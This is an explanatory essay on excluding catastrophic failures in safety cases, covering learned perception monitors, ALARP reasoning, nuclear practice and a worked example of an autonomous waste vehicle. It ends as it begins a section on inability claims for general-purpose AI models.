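Suppose the unmanned aircraft's controller and its override use the same satellite receiver. If the receiver reports a position that is off by two kilometres, the aircraft may leave its airspace even though the override works as specified. Littlewood and Rushby mention a 2008 Airbus A330 accident caused by software that failed to filter out false spikes in sensor data. They warn that such processing can be a single point of failure in a system whose other parts have backups.

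Bloomfield and Rushby criticise a design, common in self-driving cars, in which a conventional program checks each planned manoeuvre but uses the same picture of the surroundings as the learned driving system. Such a checker fails whenever perception fails, as does the speed limit that depends on knowing where a child is.

Separate sensors and separate perception software help, but neither makes failures independent. A pedestrian in black clothing on an unlit road is hard for any camera to detect, and two networks trained on the same pictures may both have learned to rely on reflective vests. Bloomfield and Rushby see no feasible way to show by testing that such failures are independent to the degree a strong safety case needs. There is also no good reason to believe that a monitor that relies on learned perception is perfect. If *p*B is close to 1, the bound is close to *p*A and the monitor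 adds almost nothing to the argument, even if it prevents many accidents in practice.

Such a monitor can still be useful as a middle layer. Bloomfield and Rushby take the idea from nuclear plants, where a limitation system often corrects a problem before the shutdown system has to act. They imagine a car whose main system classifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. A simple emergency brake would detect only an obstacle and stop the car abruptly. A learned safety system could also classify the object as an obstacle, but early enough for the car to change lanes. This would reduce the number of emergency stops, while the safety case would still rely on the brake.

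### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution detector estimates whether an input resembles a network's training data. It could be used to stop the arm whenever the camera picks up something new, such as the worker under a grey tarpaulin. Adelard advises against relying heavily on such detectors. They all assume that the training data have the same distribution as the data in service, so a gap in the training data can mislead the detector as well as the network. Improving detection can also make the network less accurate. Adelard prefers to make the network itself more robust, and wants the hazard analysis to explore what happens when an unfamiliar input causes an error.

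This advice is based on how the detectors work, not on measured detection rates. Even a high detection rate can be misleading, because unfamiliar inputs are rare. A hypothetical detector might flag 95% of unfamiliar images and wrongly flag 5% of familiar ones. If one image in 10,000 is unfamiliar, a million images produce 95 correct alarms, five misses and about 50,000 false alarms. Only about one alarm in 500 is correct, so operators may learn to ignore all the alarms.

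A detection rate also depends on which unfamiliar images the testers chose. They may have used pictures of elephants, which look nothing like a factory. A tarpaulin on the floor may look entirely familiar but be dangerous because it hides a person from the camera.

A detector that is too unreliable to stop the arm may still be useful for monitoring. If it normally flags 5% of images and one month flags 8%, something has probably changed, even though individual alarms are unreliable. An engineer can look at a sample of the flagged images and decide whether to reopen the safety case.

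### Whether the failure gives warning

Surveillance can only warn of a problem that has detectable signs before the catastrophe. A cracked pipe made of tough material usually leaks before it breaks, but the weights of a trained network don't wear out, so a dangerous fault in a controller has usually been there since its first day. If the trained arm's controller avoided reflective vests instead of people, a record of distances to workers would give no warning before the first visitor without a vest. A record of who wears a vest would give one, but only if somebody already suspected that the vests mattered.

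Other faults do leave traces. An indicator that counted how often Uber's software reclassified the same object might have exposed the weakness before the crash in Tempe.

Designers can also build a system that produces more warnings. Bloomfield and Rushby favour perception software that predicts what its sensors will show next and measures the error. If a vehicle ahead suddenly vanishes, the large error prompts the software to look for an explanation, such as a white truck that has blocked the view and blends into the clouds. The car can slow down or change lanes in the meantime. But if the software never detected an object and its surroundings look as expected, the object causes no prediction error. Some developers of general-purpose AI models look for warnings in a model's written reasoning instead.

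The form for stating an exclusion requires the designers to name an observation that would refute it. If the only such observation is the catastrophe, monitoring cannot support the exclusion. The designers then need a mechanism they can inspect, such as a steel stop, or they must give up the exclusion.

### Repairing faults found in service

Operators can learn from failures that do no harm. Bishop (2013), in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, calculates how much this helps. Suppose the software contains *N* dangerous faults. After each failure, engineers find and correct the fault with probability *p*fix, so each fault causes 1/*p*fix failures on average before it is gone. If a failure leads to an accident with probability *p*acc, then

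expected accidents over the life of the fleet ≤ *N* × *p*acc / *p*fix

This limit does not depend on how often the software fails or how many copies are in use, as long as the operator grounds the fleet after each failure until the engineers have tried to correct it.

Bishop's example is a piece of aircraft equipment with one dangerous fault. The engineers have a 10% chance of correcting the fault after each failure, and one failure in 1,000 causes an accident. The fleet then averages ten failures and 0.01 accidents. If repairs take three months and the aircraft keep flying in the meantime, the averages rise to 21 failures and 0.021 accidents. Over five years of sales, that is an average of about 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ accidents per hour, compared with 10⁻⁷ without repairs.

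Bishop (2016) summarised the conditions for this argument in a later mailing-list message, *Software Safety Requirements according to IEC 61508*. There must be a fallback that usually prevents disaster, few dangerous faults, and a good chance of correcting each fault once it appears. Learned systems often fail to meet these conditions. Nobody can count the dangerous faults in a large network. Bishop's calculation for delayed repairs also assumes that corrections introduce no new faults, but Adelard expects retraining to introduce them, in ways that may seem unrelated to the change.

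The model also provides little support for an exclusion when every failure is a catastrophe. In that case *p*acc is 1, and Bishop's example would produce ten accidents instead of 0.01. Repair can therefore support an exclusion only if the same faults usually cause harmless failures first.

Bishop acknowledged that regulators did not accept this kind of argument at the time, and that early users might face a higher risk. He thought it might be more acceptable if it supported a claim that the critical software has no faults. If that claim were wrong, there would still be about a 98% chance that the aircraft equipment never caused an accident.

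### Who can withdraw an exclusion

Monitoring helps only if someone acts on the results. In the US, the FAA can order aircraft operators to correct a fault or work around it, and can ground a whole fleet, as it did with the 737 MAX in 2019. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and Electrabel shut down its own reactors in 2014. At Fukushima, by contrast, neither TEPCO nor its regulator acted on the 15-metre tsunami estimate in time.

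TEPCO's failure suggests that the safety case should state in advance what will happen, since an operator who is losing money every day will find reasons to wait for more data. The owner named in the exclusion should be able to stop the system without first proving that it is dangerous, and the regulator should be able to do so if the owner does not. The following rules would cover most cases:

| Event | Response |
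|---|---|
| The excluded failure happens, or someone makes the observation that refutes the exclusion. | Stop the system and withdraw the exclusion. |
| An indicator crosses its threshold. | Suspend the exclusion and restrict the system until engineers have explained the reading. |
| Developers retrain the component, or someone changes the sensors or the surroundings. | Treat the exclusion as unproven until engineers have checked every entry that the change affects. |
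| The surveillance stops working, for example because a log is missing. | Restrict the system if the gap lasts longer than the safety case allows. |

An owner may restore a suspended exclusion when the cause turns out to be harmless, such as a faulty light meter that registered darkness at noon, but should not restore it merely by raising the threshold. Engineers who want a higher threshold should justify it as they would have before the system entered service, and someone who is not responsible for the system's output should approve it.

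## Whether an excluded failure still needs mitigation

Some excluded failures give no warning, so even careful monitoring may not lead anyone to withdraw the exclusion in time. Designers must therefore decide whether to prepare for a failure that their own safety case rules out. For example, the owners of the short robot arm could put an emergency stop button outside the wall and foam on the gripper. The money is wasted if the arm really cannot reach anyone, but these measures might save a worker's life if a maintenance crew has fitted a longer gripper.

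### The case for always requiring mitigation

As the earlier example of a 10⁻⁹ failure rate showed, even a small doubt about an argument can outweigh the probability it claims. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give the general formula:

total risk = (risk if the argument is sound × chance that it is sound) + (risk if it is unsound × chance that it is unsound)

Suppose a safety case puts the chance of a catastrophe over a system's life at one in a billion. A reviewer thinks there is a 1% chance that the argument is unsound, and that the chance of the catastrophe would then be one in 1,000. The total is

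(10⁻⁹ × 0.99) + (10⁻³ × 0.01) ≈ 10⁻⁵

or one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the figure in the safety case. Almost all of it comes from the second pair of brackets. If the designers improved their own estimate from one in a billion to one in a trillion, the total would hardly change.

Claiming that the failure is physically impossible makes the first pair of brackets zero but does not change the second. Extremely small figures have the same effect. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions a talk at Oxford in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Nobody can be that sure of an argument, so almost all of the risk comes from the chance that the argument is wrong.

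A doubt of 1% is not excessive, given how often careful people make mistakes. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model suggesting that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get roughly 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on them.

Long arguments give more opportunities for error. The safety report for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York State, relied on a calculation of about 30 steps that put the chance of destroying the Earth below two in a billion per year. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the claimed risk.

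The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in the argument for its safety. Physicists had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and still put the risk below one in a trillion per year. An unsound argument can have a true conclusion, so a reviewer who finds a flaw in the argument against a catastrophe should not assume from this alone that the catastrophe is likely.

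Experts also sometimes underestimate danger. The designers of Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954, predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons, but their model left out a reaction that supplied most of the energy. The explosion reached 15 megatons, and its fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

### Reducing the doubt or adding a mitigation

The formula also allows a comparison between improving the argument and preparing for its failure. Starting from the same example, the chance of a catastrophe that nothing limits would be:

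| Change | Remaining risk |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100,000 |
| Halve the doubt, to 0.5% | 1 in 200,000 |
| Add a mitigation that works nine times in ten | 1 in 1 million |
| Add a second, fully independent argument, also with 1% doubt | about 1 in 10 million |

The designers could match the mitigation by checking the existing argument only if they reduced the doubt from 1% to 0.1%. That is difficult because each review tends to find less than the one before.

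The mitigation has to work nine times in ten when the argument for excluding the failure is wrong, and those cases may be worse than the ones its designers had in mind. At Fukushima Daiichi, the severe accident measures needed power and instruments that the tsunami had knocked out. A mitigation that worked in fewer than half of the cases where the argument is wrong would reduce the risk less than halving the doubt about the argument would.

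General-purpose equipment has the advantage that nobody has to predict how the exclusion will fail. Since Fukushima, the IAEA has required new plants to have features that let crews connect portable equipment for power and cooling, and it suggests storing this equipment some distance from the reactors. A portable pump may help with both kinds of threat that Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish, those that engineers knew about but considered incredible and those that nobody imagined.

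The last row of the table looks best, but two arguments are seldom fully independent. Mangano and a colleague came close to independence in their safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. They argued that any black holes the collider produced would quickly evaporate. If that were wrong, the black holes would probably keep an electric charge, and the Earth would long ago have stopped similar ones produced by cosmic rays without being harmed. If that were wrong too, the dangerous kinds would already have destroyed certain stars that astronomers can still see. Each later argument covers cases in which the previous one fails. The makers of the trained robot arm would find it hard to build a similar set of arguments, because most of theirs depend on the same training images.

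### The case against

No equipment could mitigate a collider destroying the Earth, so all the effort has to go into the argument that this will not happen. Less extreme failures can also be irreversible. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of secret information, which nobody can recover once it leaks. They write elsewhere that resilience, meaning recovery after a failure, does not directly apply to systems that are too important to fail, although similar techniques could provide early warning.

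Mitigations also introduce failures of their own, as a fire suppression system does. In some reactors, the control rods can melt before the fuel does, and water added to limit the accident could then restart the chain reaction if it contains no boron. Opening a vent can keep a containment from bursting, but it releases some radioactive material. The American pipe restraints, meant to limit the effects of a break, hindered inspection and so weakened the evidence that the pipes would not break. The Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian during a manoeuvre meant to make the situation safer.

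The formula helps show when a mitigation does more harm than good. In the example, a mitigation that works nine times in ten removes a risk of about nine in a million, so it makes matters worse if its own chance of causing an equally bad accident is higher than that. Designers who believed their own figure of one in a billion for the failure would have to set the limit at 0.9 in a billion, which hardly any equipment could meet. Two engineers can therefore agree about how often a valve opens by mistake and still disagree about whether to install it, because one doubts the exclusion more than the other.

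Money and attention may do more good if spent on other risks. If the catastrophe would kill 150 people, the mitigation saves 0.00135 lives on average. A handrail that removes a 1 in 100 chance of a fatal fall saves 0.01 lives, about seven times as many, and probably costs less. Requiring a separate mitigation for every excluded failure would also undo much of the benefit of excluding failures, because engineers would again have to analyse each one in detail.

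Critics can also object that if tiny probabilities justify mitigation, anyone can demand almost any precaution by describing a large enough disaster. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares the warnings before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* with warnings about AI, discusses this objection under its usual name, "Pascal's mugging". Ord and colleagues reply that although dropping a pencil might conceivably end the world, there is no plausible way for it to do so, and *not* dropping it seems just as likely to. They also limit their method to very high stakes, and would ignore an extra one-in-a-million chance of a house fire.

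A reviewer can apply the same test by asking how the exclusion might fail. The short arm could plausibly reach someone if it were fitted with a longer gripper, and an emergency stop would help if that happened. A safety case doesn't need a mitigation for a wall vanishing, because that isn't plausible.

### How the nuclear rules fit together

The IAEA reserves practical elimination for accidents that designers cannot mitigate by reasonably practicable means, but still calls for emergency planning. It adds that practical elimination is not an alternative to mitigating severe accidents, which seems odd given that restriction. All of the pressure vessel's protection is in the first layer of defence in depth, so the vessel seems exempt from layered protection.

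Because elimination is restricted to accidents that cannot be mitigated, designers have to ask whether they could manage an accident before they try to eliminate it. For the shell of a steam generator, for example, they can show either that a failure is extremely unlikely or that the containment would withstand it. For the pressure vessel, they have only the first option.

The requirement for mitigation applies to the plant as a whole. Designers who have eliminated a core melt at high pressure still have to provide for one at low pressure. They cannot leave out containment cooling on the grounds that they have dealt with the worst cases. The IAEA describes practical elimination as a complement to defence in depth that can reveal where the plant needs extra prevention.

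Emergency planning remains in place because it is useful after many kinds of accident, including those that designers thought they had eliminated. Some measures may still help after an accident that "cannot be mitigated by reasonably practicable means". An evacuation after an early release, for example, would still protect some people, although it would come too late for others. The IAEA wants designers to reduce the need for such measures, or even remove it "in technical terms", but accepts that the authorities may still require them.

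The statement about the vessel means that designers cannot use the containment in their argument to excuse a poor vessel. But it does not allow them to build a plant without a containment or an evacuation plan. It also appears in an annex, which the IAEA does not count as an integral part of the guide, so it could not override the main text.

Nuclear designers therefore have to look for a specific mitigation before they exclude a failure, but not every excluded failure needs one. They also have to keep the general protections after excluding it.

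### Reasonable practicability

The IAEA's rule depends on what is "reasonably practicable", and British law has a well-known test for this. *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for new staff at the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, explains how to judge whether a risk is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The people responsible for the risk compare it with the money, time and trouble needed to reduce it. They must take a measure unless this burden would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit, even if the burden is somewhat greater than the benefit. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* explains that they subtract savings, such as lower repair bills, from the cost of the measure.

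The test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about whether a mine owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. The Court of Appeal called "reasonably practicable" a "narrower term than 'physically possible'". Mine owners did not have to take every possible precaution, but they had to justify leaving out the ones they did not take.

Most cases involve no calculation. HSE expects people to follow established good practice or show that they have something at least as effective. If machines like the short arm normally have an emergency stop, its owners need one too, however good their argument about the wall. If a technology is too new to have an established practice, the owners adopt whatever existing practice fits and consider what else they could do.

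The earlier example shows how a calculation might settle a disputed case. The catastrophe would kill 150 people, and the mitigation would have a 90% chance of saving them all. Suppose that preventing a death is worth £2 million, and that a cost becomes grossly disproportionate at ten times the benefit. Both figures are invented. At a total risk of one in 100,000, the benefit is £2,700, and the owners would have to spend up to £27,000. At the safety case's own figure of one in a billion, the benefit is 27 pence and the limit is £2.70. An alarm and an escape route costing £20,000 would therefore be compulsory at the first risk figure but grossly disproportionate at the second, and the two figures differ only because the first includes doubt about the safety case's argument.

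A £1 million blast wall would fail the test in both calculations. But if the reviewer thought an unsound argument would leave a one in ten chance of catastrophe, instead of one in 1,000, the limit would rise to £2.7 million and the wall would be compulsory too. HSE treats such calculations as one consideration among several, including public concern about high hazards.

The multiple of ten also matters, and the law behind it may change. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce (2025), which the government appointed to review nuclear regulation, reported complaints that interpretations of the gross disproportion test encourage excessive caution and add cost and delay. According to the law firm Burges Salmon's *A proportionate approach to health safety risk*, the taskforce's final report recommended asking whether a measure is proportionate, instead of whether its cost is grossly disproportionate.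 The firm also quotes a court that called the existing test "an unjustified gloss on statutory wording". SHP's *Legislation and proportionality* points out that *Edwards* was a personal injury claim and predates the 1974 Act to which HSE applies it.

In *Building our nuclear nation* (March 2026), the UK government announced a plan to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation. It intended to consult by the summer and finalise any changes before the end of the year. If the law required only measures whose benefits at least equalled their cost, the limit in the example would fall from £27,000 to £2,700, and the owners could leave out the alarm.

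### Using one to excuse the lack of the other

A mitigation can make designers too willing to accept a weak exclusion. Suppose they accept an argument with 20% doubt instead of 1% because they know a backup exists. If the backup works nine times in ten, the remaining risk is about two in 100,000, twice the risk of the stronger exclusion with no mitigation. Uber's engineers similarly relied on a backup when they limited the car's emergency braking and left the rest to the operator.

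A developer may also be tempted to exclude a failure because preparing for it would be expensive. Whatever its reasons, EDF excluded a steam line break at Flamanville 3 and had no other design to fall back on when the welds turned out to be poor. A mitigation that might have been practicable at the design stage would by then have meant rebuilding part of a nearly finished plant. A reviewer should therefore check when the exclusion first appeared in the project's records. If it appeared just after someone had worked out what the mitigation would cost, the argument deserves a closer look.

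### A rule for reviewers

A reviewer can guard against both temptations by assessing the exclusion as if there were no mitigation, and the mitigation as if the exclusion had already failed:

1. Ignore all mitigations and decide whether the exclusion is good enough. If it is not, reject it and have the designers analyse the failure as an ordinary hazard.
2. If it is good enough, suppose that the failure happens anyway and list what could limit the harm. Keep the general emergency arrangements and whatever is good practice for similar systems.
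3. For each further measure, estimate the benefit from the total risk, including the doubt about the argument. Count only the cases in which the measure would still work, and subtract any harm it could cause.
4. Require the measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to that benefit.
5. If no measure would help much, ask for a second argument that does not share the assumptions of the first. Refuse the system if the remaining risk is still too high for the harm involved.

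The short arm passes the first step, and its owners would keep the emergency stop as good practice. They would probably also add the foam, because it is cheap and would soften a blow from a longer gripper. The trained arm fails the first step because no mechanism rules out the failure, so its makers have to work out how fast it could hit someone and how quickly they could stop it. A reactor vessel reaches the last step.

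People who want mitigation in every case would object to the fourth step because the chance of catastrophe if the argument is unsound is a guess. In the example, a different guess made a £1 million wall compulsory. Owners who dislike a measure can choose a guess that rules it out, whereas a fixed requirement gives them less discretion. Opponents of a fixed requirement can reply that it would also force owners to install equipment that does more harm than good. *Big Bang, Low Bar* defends using rough probabilities on the grounds that doing nothing is also a choice, and people have to compare it with the other options somehow.

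The positions differ most on failures that nobody can mitigate. Nuclear regulators accept a well-made vessel as grounds for licensing a reactor, while Downer and Ramana think no society should accept the consequences of a major accident. Ord and colleagues examined an even harder case, the Large Hadron Collider. If people would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety argument had only a one in 10,000 chance of being unsound, the chance of disaster given an unsound argument would have to be below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues knew of no evidence for such a low figure and wanted further analysis before anyone relied on the safety report. CERN started the collider in 2008 without settling the question.

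## A worked example: a learned vehicle that carries waste packages

This example uses an invented vehicle that carries boxes of radioactive waste between buildings on a nuclear site. It carries one box at a time and makes 2,000 moves a year for ten years. A neural network trained on camera images chooses its path and detects people and obstacles. The example is plausible because Adelard lists the transport of nuclear material around a site among the possible uses of autonomous vehicles.

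The vehicle weighs 15 tonnes, and a full box weighs up to 25 tonnes. The gearbox limits the speed to 3 m/s, and the lift can raise the underside of a box no more than 1.5 metres above the ground. The vehicle works in a walled compound whose highest surface, a loading bay, is 1.2 metres above the lowest. Workers also use the compound.

The site's engineers want to exclude two failures. In one, the vehicle drops a box from higher than the box is qualified to survive. In the other, it hits a worker.

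### The UK nuclear AI sandbox

In a regulatory sandbox, companies and regulators work through a proposed use of a new technology before anyone applies for permission. Britain's nuclear regulators first tried this with AI in 2023, using mock safety cases. The final report, ONR and the Environment Agency's *Regulators’ Pioneer Fund (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology)*, covers two applications. One was AI that helps find defects in plant structures, and the other was a robotic glovebox, a sealed container in which robot arms handle highly radioactive material.

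One danger was that an arm might break through the glovebox. The participants' main solution was to replace the glovebox with a containment strong enough to withstand any force a faulty arm might exert. Nothing the AI did could then cause a leak in this way.

The participants did not think anyone could yet put a reliability figure on an AI component. Where its failure could have serious consequences, they advised designers to assume that it fails with a probability of 1 and to use the rest of the system to protect against this. The system should then go into a safe state by itself and leave the operator enough time to decide what to do.

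ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes a second round of sandboxing, with proposals from four nuclear companies. In one proposal, a network picks out particular items from mixed waste. It finds about 80% of them, whereas the current manual process puts no waste in the wrong category. A separate gamma detector, which contains no AI, then checks the items the network has identified. A reviewer would still have to ask what happens to the roughly 20% that the network misses.

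ONR found no fundamental reason why such proposals would be incompatible with existing regulation, but neither report is a formal regulatory position. The second round covered only networks that perform a single task and stop learning before they enter service. The network in the invented vehicle also stops learning before it enters service.

### Excluding the drop

Radioactive Waste Management's *Specification for Waste Packages Containing Low Heat Generating Waste* gives the drop heights that designers must consider for packages bound for Britain's planned underground disposal facility:

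| Class of package | Onto a flat, unyielding surface | Onto an "aggressive" target, such as another package |
|---|---|---|
| Unshielded | 11 m | 10 m |
| Shielded | 10 m | Not yet defined |
| Robust shielded | 7.5 m | 6 m |

The vehicle carries robust shielded boxes. The compound contains kerbs, posts and other boxes, so the engineers use the 6-metre figure.

A box can "survive" a fall and still be damaged. Radioactive Waste Management requires the release of radioactive material to be low and predictable, but it doesn't have to be zero. The safety case therefore still treats falls from less than 6 metres as ordinary accidents, and the engineers have to estimate the release and plan the clean-up.

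The longest possible fall is from a fully raised lift at the edge of the loading bay, which is 1.5 + 1.2 = 2.7 metres. The box would also keep the forward speed of the vehicle. A speed of 3 m/s carries as much energy as a fall of

3² / (2 × 9.8) ≈ 0.46 metres

so the worst impact is equivalent to a fall of about 3.2 metres, just over half the qualified height. A box that slid off sideways would land on an edge, so the engineers also have to check that the drop tests covered that position.

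Because the network may leave the planned route, the engineers have to survey every place that the vehicle could physically reach. The compound walls must be strong enough to stop a loaded vehicle at full speed. With these facts, they can complete the form for stating an exclusion:

| Entry | Drop from above the qualified height |
|---|---|
| Failure | A box falls from the vehicle with an impact equivalent to a fall of more than 6 metres. |
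| Conditions | The vehicle has its original lift and gearbox, stays inside the compound, and carries only robust shielded boxes qualified for 6 metres. |
| Mechanism that precludes the failure | The lift, the ground levels and the gearbox limit the impact to the equivalent of 3.2 metres, and the walls keep the vehicle in. |
| Evidence | Measurements of the lift at full height, a survey of the ground, calculations for the gearbox and walls, and drop-test records for this type of box. |
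| Owner | The site's transport engineer, who must approve any change to the vehicle, the compound or the list of boxes. |
| Observation that would refute it | A possible fall equivalent to more than 6 metres, or a box on the vehicle without a matching qualification record. |

None of this depends on how the network works. Mulvana, Marsland and colleagues (2024), in *Implementing autonomy in nuclear robotics; an experience-informed review of applying SACE*, describe an example safety case for a robotic glovebox, which they supplied to ONR's sandbox. Part of the hardware was already fixed when they began, and they suggest that using this information early may reduce the number of scenarios to analyse. The lift reduces that number here, because nobody has to work out why the network might try to raise a box to 7 metres.

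The exclusion can still become false if the site changes. A companion volume on standard containers, Nuclear Waste Services' *Specification for Waste Packages Containing Low Heat Generating Waste* (2022), supplies realistic details for some of the ways:

| What could defeat the exclusion | Example | Inspection that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| A ramp or a pit | A new ramp leads to a floor 4.5 metres above the yard, so the worst impact is equivalent to a fall of about 6.5 metres. | A new survey after any building work, and a walk round the compound before the first move of the day |
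| A modified lift | Someone fits a taller lift for stacking boxes. Stacker trucks may build stacks up to 11 metres high. | A measurement of the lift at full height after every repair |
| A different package | The vehicle collects a concrete drum. At 8 tonnes or less, it is easy to carry, but its class has no defined height for an aggressive target. | A check of the identification number on the package before each lift |
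| An aged box | A box has corroded in storage, although its design should keep its integrity for at least 150 years. | An examination of each box before it leaves the store |

Checking the identification number matters most because the package changes with every move, while the lift and the ground may stay the same for years.

### Trying to exclude the collision

The engineers cannot complete the form's third entry for the collision. The vehicle is heavy and fast enough to kill the workers who share the compound with it. Only the network's response to camera images prevents a collision, and nobody can explain why that response will always be correct.

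Mulvana and colleagues used a form of decision analysis that compares the real situation at each decision with the situation as the robot's software represents it. The vehicle's network could classify an empty path as occupied, which would make the vehicle stop unnecessarily, or classify an occupied path as empty, in which case the vehicle would drive on. Mulvana and colleagues had few environmental conditions to consider because engineers can control the lighting and humidity in a glovebox. The compound has fog, low sun and wet ground, and each could cause the second kind of error.

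The engineers therefore turn to testing. The vehicle completes 10,000 test moves without a collision, equivalent to five years of normal work. Suppose an assessor was 90% confident before the tests that the network had no fault that could cause a collision. The conservative Bayesian formula then gives a chance of at least about 96% that the next 20,000 moves will be free of collisions. The chance of at least one collision in the vehicle's life could therefore be as high as 4%.

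In this worst case, a faulty vehicle hits someone about once in 18,000 moves. It has a 57% chance of passing all the tests, but only a 32% chance of completing the ten years without a collision.

If the assessor had started with 99% confidence, the same tests would limit the chance of a collision to about 0.4%. If the assessor started with 90% confidence, the engineers would need almost 8 million clean test moves, or nearly 4,000 years of normal work, to limit that chance to one in 10,000. A failure with a 4% or even 0.4% chance is unlikely but not precluded.

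Even the 4% may be too optimistic. The participants in the 2023 sandbox would have asked where the 90% came from, since they did not think anyone could give such a figure for an AI component. Most test moves also provide little evidence. If a worker crosses the vehicle's path in one move in 50, 10,000 moves include only 200 encounters. If the tests were run at another site, the engineers would have to validate the network again for this one.

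### Adding a speed limit and a stop sensor

The engineers now add two conventional protections. A new gearbox limits the vehicle to 1 m/s, and a laser scanner applies the brakes when anything is too close ahead. The scanner measures distance without classifying objects, so it stops the vehicle whether the object is a worker or an empty crate.

The speed limit makes the scanner practical, although a 40-tonne vehicle can still crush someone at walking pace. Suppose that the brakes take half a second to respond and then slow the vehicle by 1 m/s every second, gently enough to keep the box in place. The vehicle then takes 1.5 seconds to stop from 1 m/s and travels 1 metre. A worker walking towards it at 1.6 m/s covers another 2.4 metres in that time, so the scanner must react at a distance of at least 3.4 metres. The engineers set it to 4 metres. At the old speed of 3 m/s, the scanner would have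 needed to react at 11.6 metres, and the vehicle would have kept stopping for distant objects.

To recompute the chance of a collision, the engineers make these assumptions:

- The scanner shares no camera, computer or power supply with the network, and the network cannot override it.
- If its design is correct, the scanner fails to stop the vehicle once in 1,000 demands. The assessor is 95% confident of this, and assumes that otherwise it always fails.
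- The assessor's doubts about the scanner are independent of her doubts about the network.
- The site withdraws the vehicle the first time the scanner has to prevent a collision.
- There is a further chance of 0.1% over the ten years that something defeats both protections, such as a worker stepping out of a doorway right in front of the vehicle.

The engineers must also run the 10,000 test moves with the scanner switched off, or count each collision the scanner prevents as a failure of the network. Otherwise it would hide the faults that the tests are meant to find.

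Bloomfield (2024) weights a claimed failure probability by the confidence in it, much like the formula for total risk in the previous section. For the scanner, the result is

(0.001 × 0.95) + (1 × 0.05) ≈ 0.051

Multiplying this by the chance that the network fails and adding the 0.1% gives these results. The last row follows the advice from the 2023 sandbox and assumes that the network is certain to drive at someone sooner or later.

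| Assumption about the network | Chance of a collision in ten years without the protections | With the protections |
|---|---|---|
| 90% prior confidence in fault-freeness, then 10,000 clean test moves | up to 4% | up to 0.3% |
| 99% prior confidence, then the same tests | up to 0.4% | up to 0.12% |
| Certain to fail | 100% | 5.2% |

The protections reduce the risk in every row, but they do not make the collision a precluded failure. In the second row, most of the remaining risk is the 0.1% for events that defeat both protections, so further work on the network would reduce it only slightly. In the last row, nearly all of the remaining risk comes from doubt about the scanner. Raising confidence in the scanner from 95% to 99% would reduce the risk from 5.2% to about 1.2%, and engineers know much more about assuring laser scanners than neural networks.

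Unnecessary stops can also expose workers to radiation, because the vehicle stays where it is after each stop until someone has looked around it. Nuclear Waste Services applies transport limits that allow a dose rate of up to 0.1 millisieverts per hour at 2 metres from the package. If a worker spent ten minutes at that distance after each of 100 unnecessary stops a year, they would receive about 1.7 millisieverts a year, not far below what most people receive from natural sources. A remote camera would avoid most of this dose.

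### The reviewer's verdicts

For the drop, a reviewer could write:

> The exclusion is accepted because the failure is physically impossible. No output of the network can produce an impact worse than a fall of 3.2 metres, and the boxes are qualified for a fall of 6 metres. This applies only to the listed type of box, the current vehicle and the surveyed compound. Falls from lower heights stay in the safety case.

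A survey that found a possible fall of more than 6 metres would overturn this verdict. So would evidence that the boxes in use are weaker than those in the drop tests, for instance because a supplier had worked to a lower standard, as at Flamanville. The site also has to keep its emergency plan because, as Radioactive Waste Management points out, British emergency regulations require an evaluation of all accident scenarios, however improbable.

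The verdict on the collision depends partly on the cost of further protection. Suppose that a fence with gates that cut the vehicle's power would cost £200,000 and prevent nine out of ten collisions, each of which would kill one worker. With the invented values from the previous section, £2 million per death prevented and a factor of ten for gross disproportion, the site would have to spend up to about £55,000 if the risk were 0.3%. At 5.2%, the limit would be about £935,000. The fence is therefore compulsory only if the reviewer gives the network little or no credit. Following the sandbox's advice, she gives it none:

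> The exclusion is rejected because the safety case identifies no mechanism that prevents the vehicle from hitting a worker. The collision should be analysed as an ordinary hazard. The speed limit and the scanner should stay, and the fence should be installed before the vehicle enters service.

Another 10,000 clean test moves would not change the reviewer's verdict, because they would reduce the 4% in the first row only to 2.6% and the form would still list no mechanism. She would change her mind if the engineers showed that nobody can be in the compound while the vehicle can move. The fence might let them argue this, but they could claim only that a collision is extremely unlikely, because the gates depend on switches, which can fail, and a worker could climb over.

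## Exclusion claims for general-purpose AI models

The waste vehicle's lift limited how far a box could fall, whatever the network did. Nothing similar limits a general-purpose AI model, such as the language model behind a chatbot or coding assistant. It can attempt almost any task that involves text, code or computer commands, and the harm it could do depends largely on what it has learned. Developers who want to exclude a catastrophe have therefore argued that their models lack the skill to cause one.

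This is an inability claim, which Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) define in *Safety case template for frontier AI* as the claim that a system cannot do something even without any safeguards. They considered it the simplest and best understood argument about a model's behaviour, and thought developers were largely relying on it, explicitly or not.

An inability claim can be very convincing. A model that can't write a working ten-line program won't break into a power grid, and we can be sure of that without understanding neural networks. The claim becomes doubtful when the model is close enough to having the dangerous skill that the result depends on how people test it.

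### The cyber inability template of 2024

Goemans and colleagues, from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK's AI Safety Institute, set out how a developer could argue that releasing a model creates no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. They did not set a numerical limit for acceptable risk because they thought nobody could yet measure such risks reliably enough to compare them with a limit.

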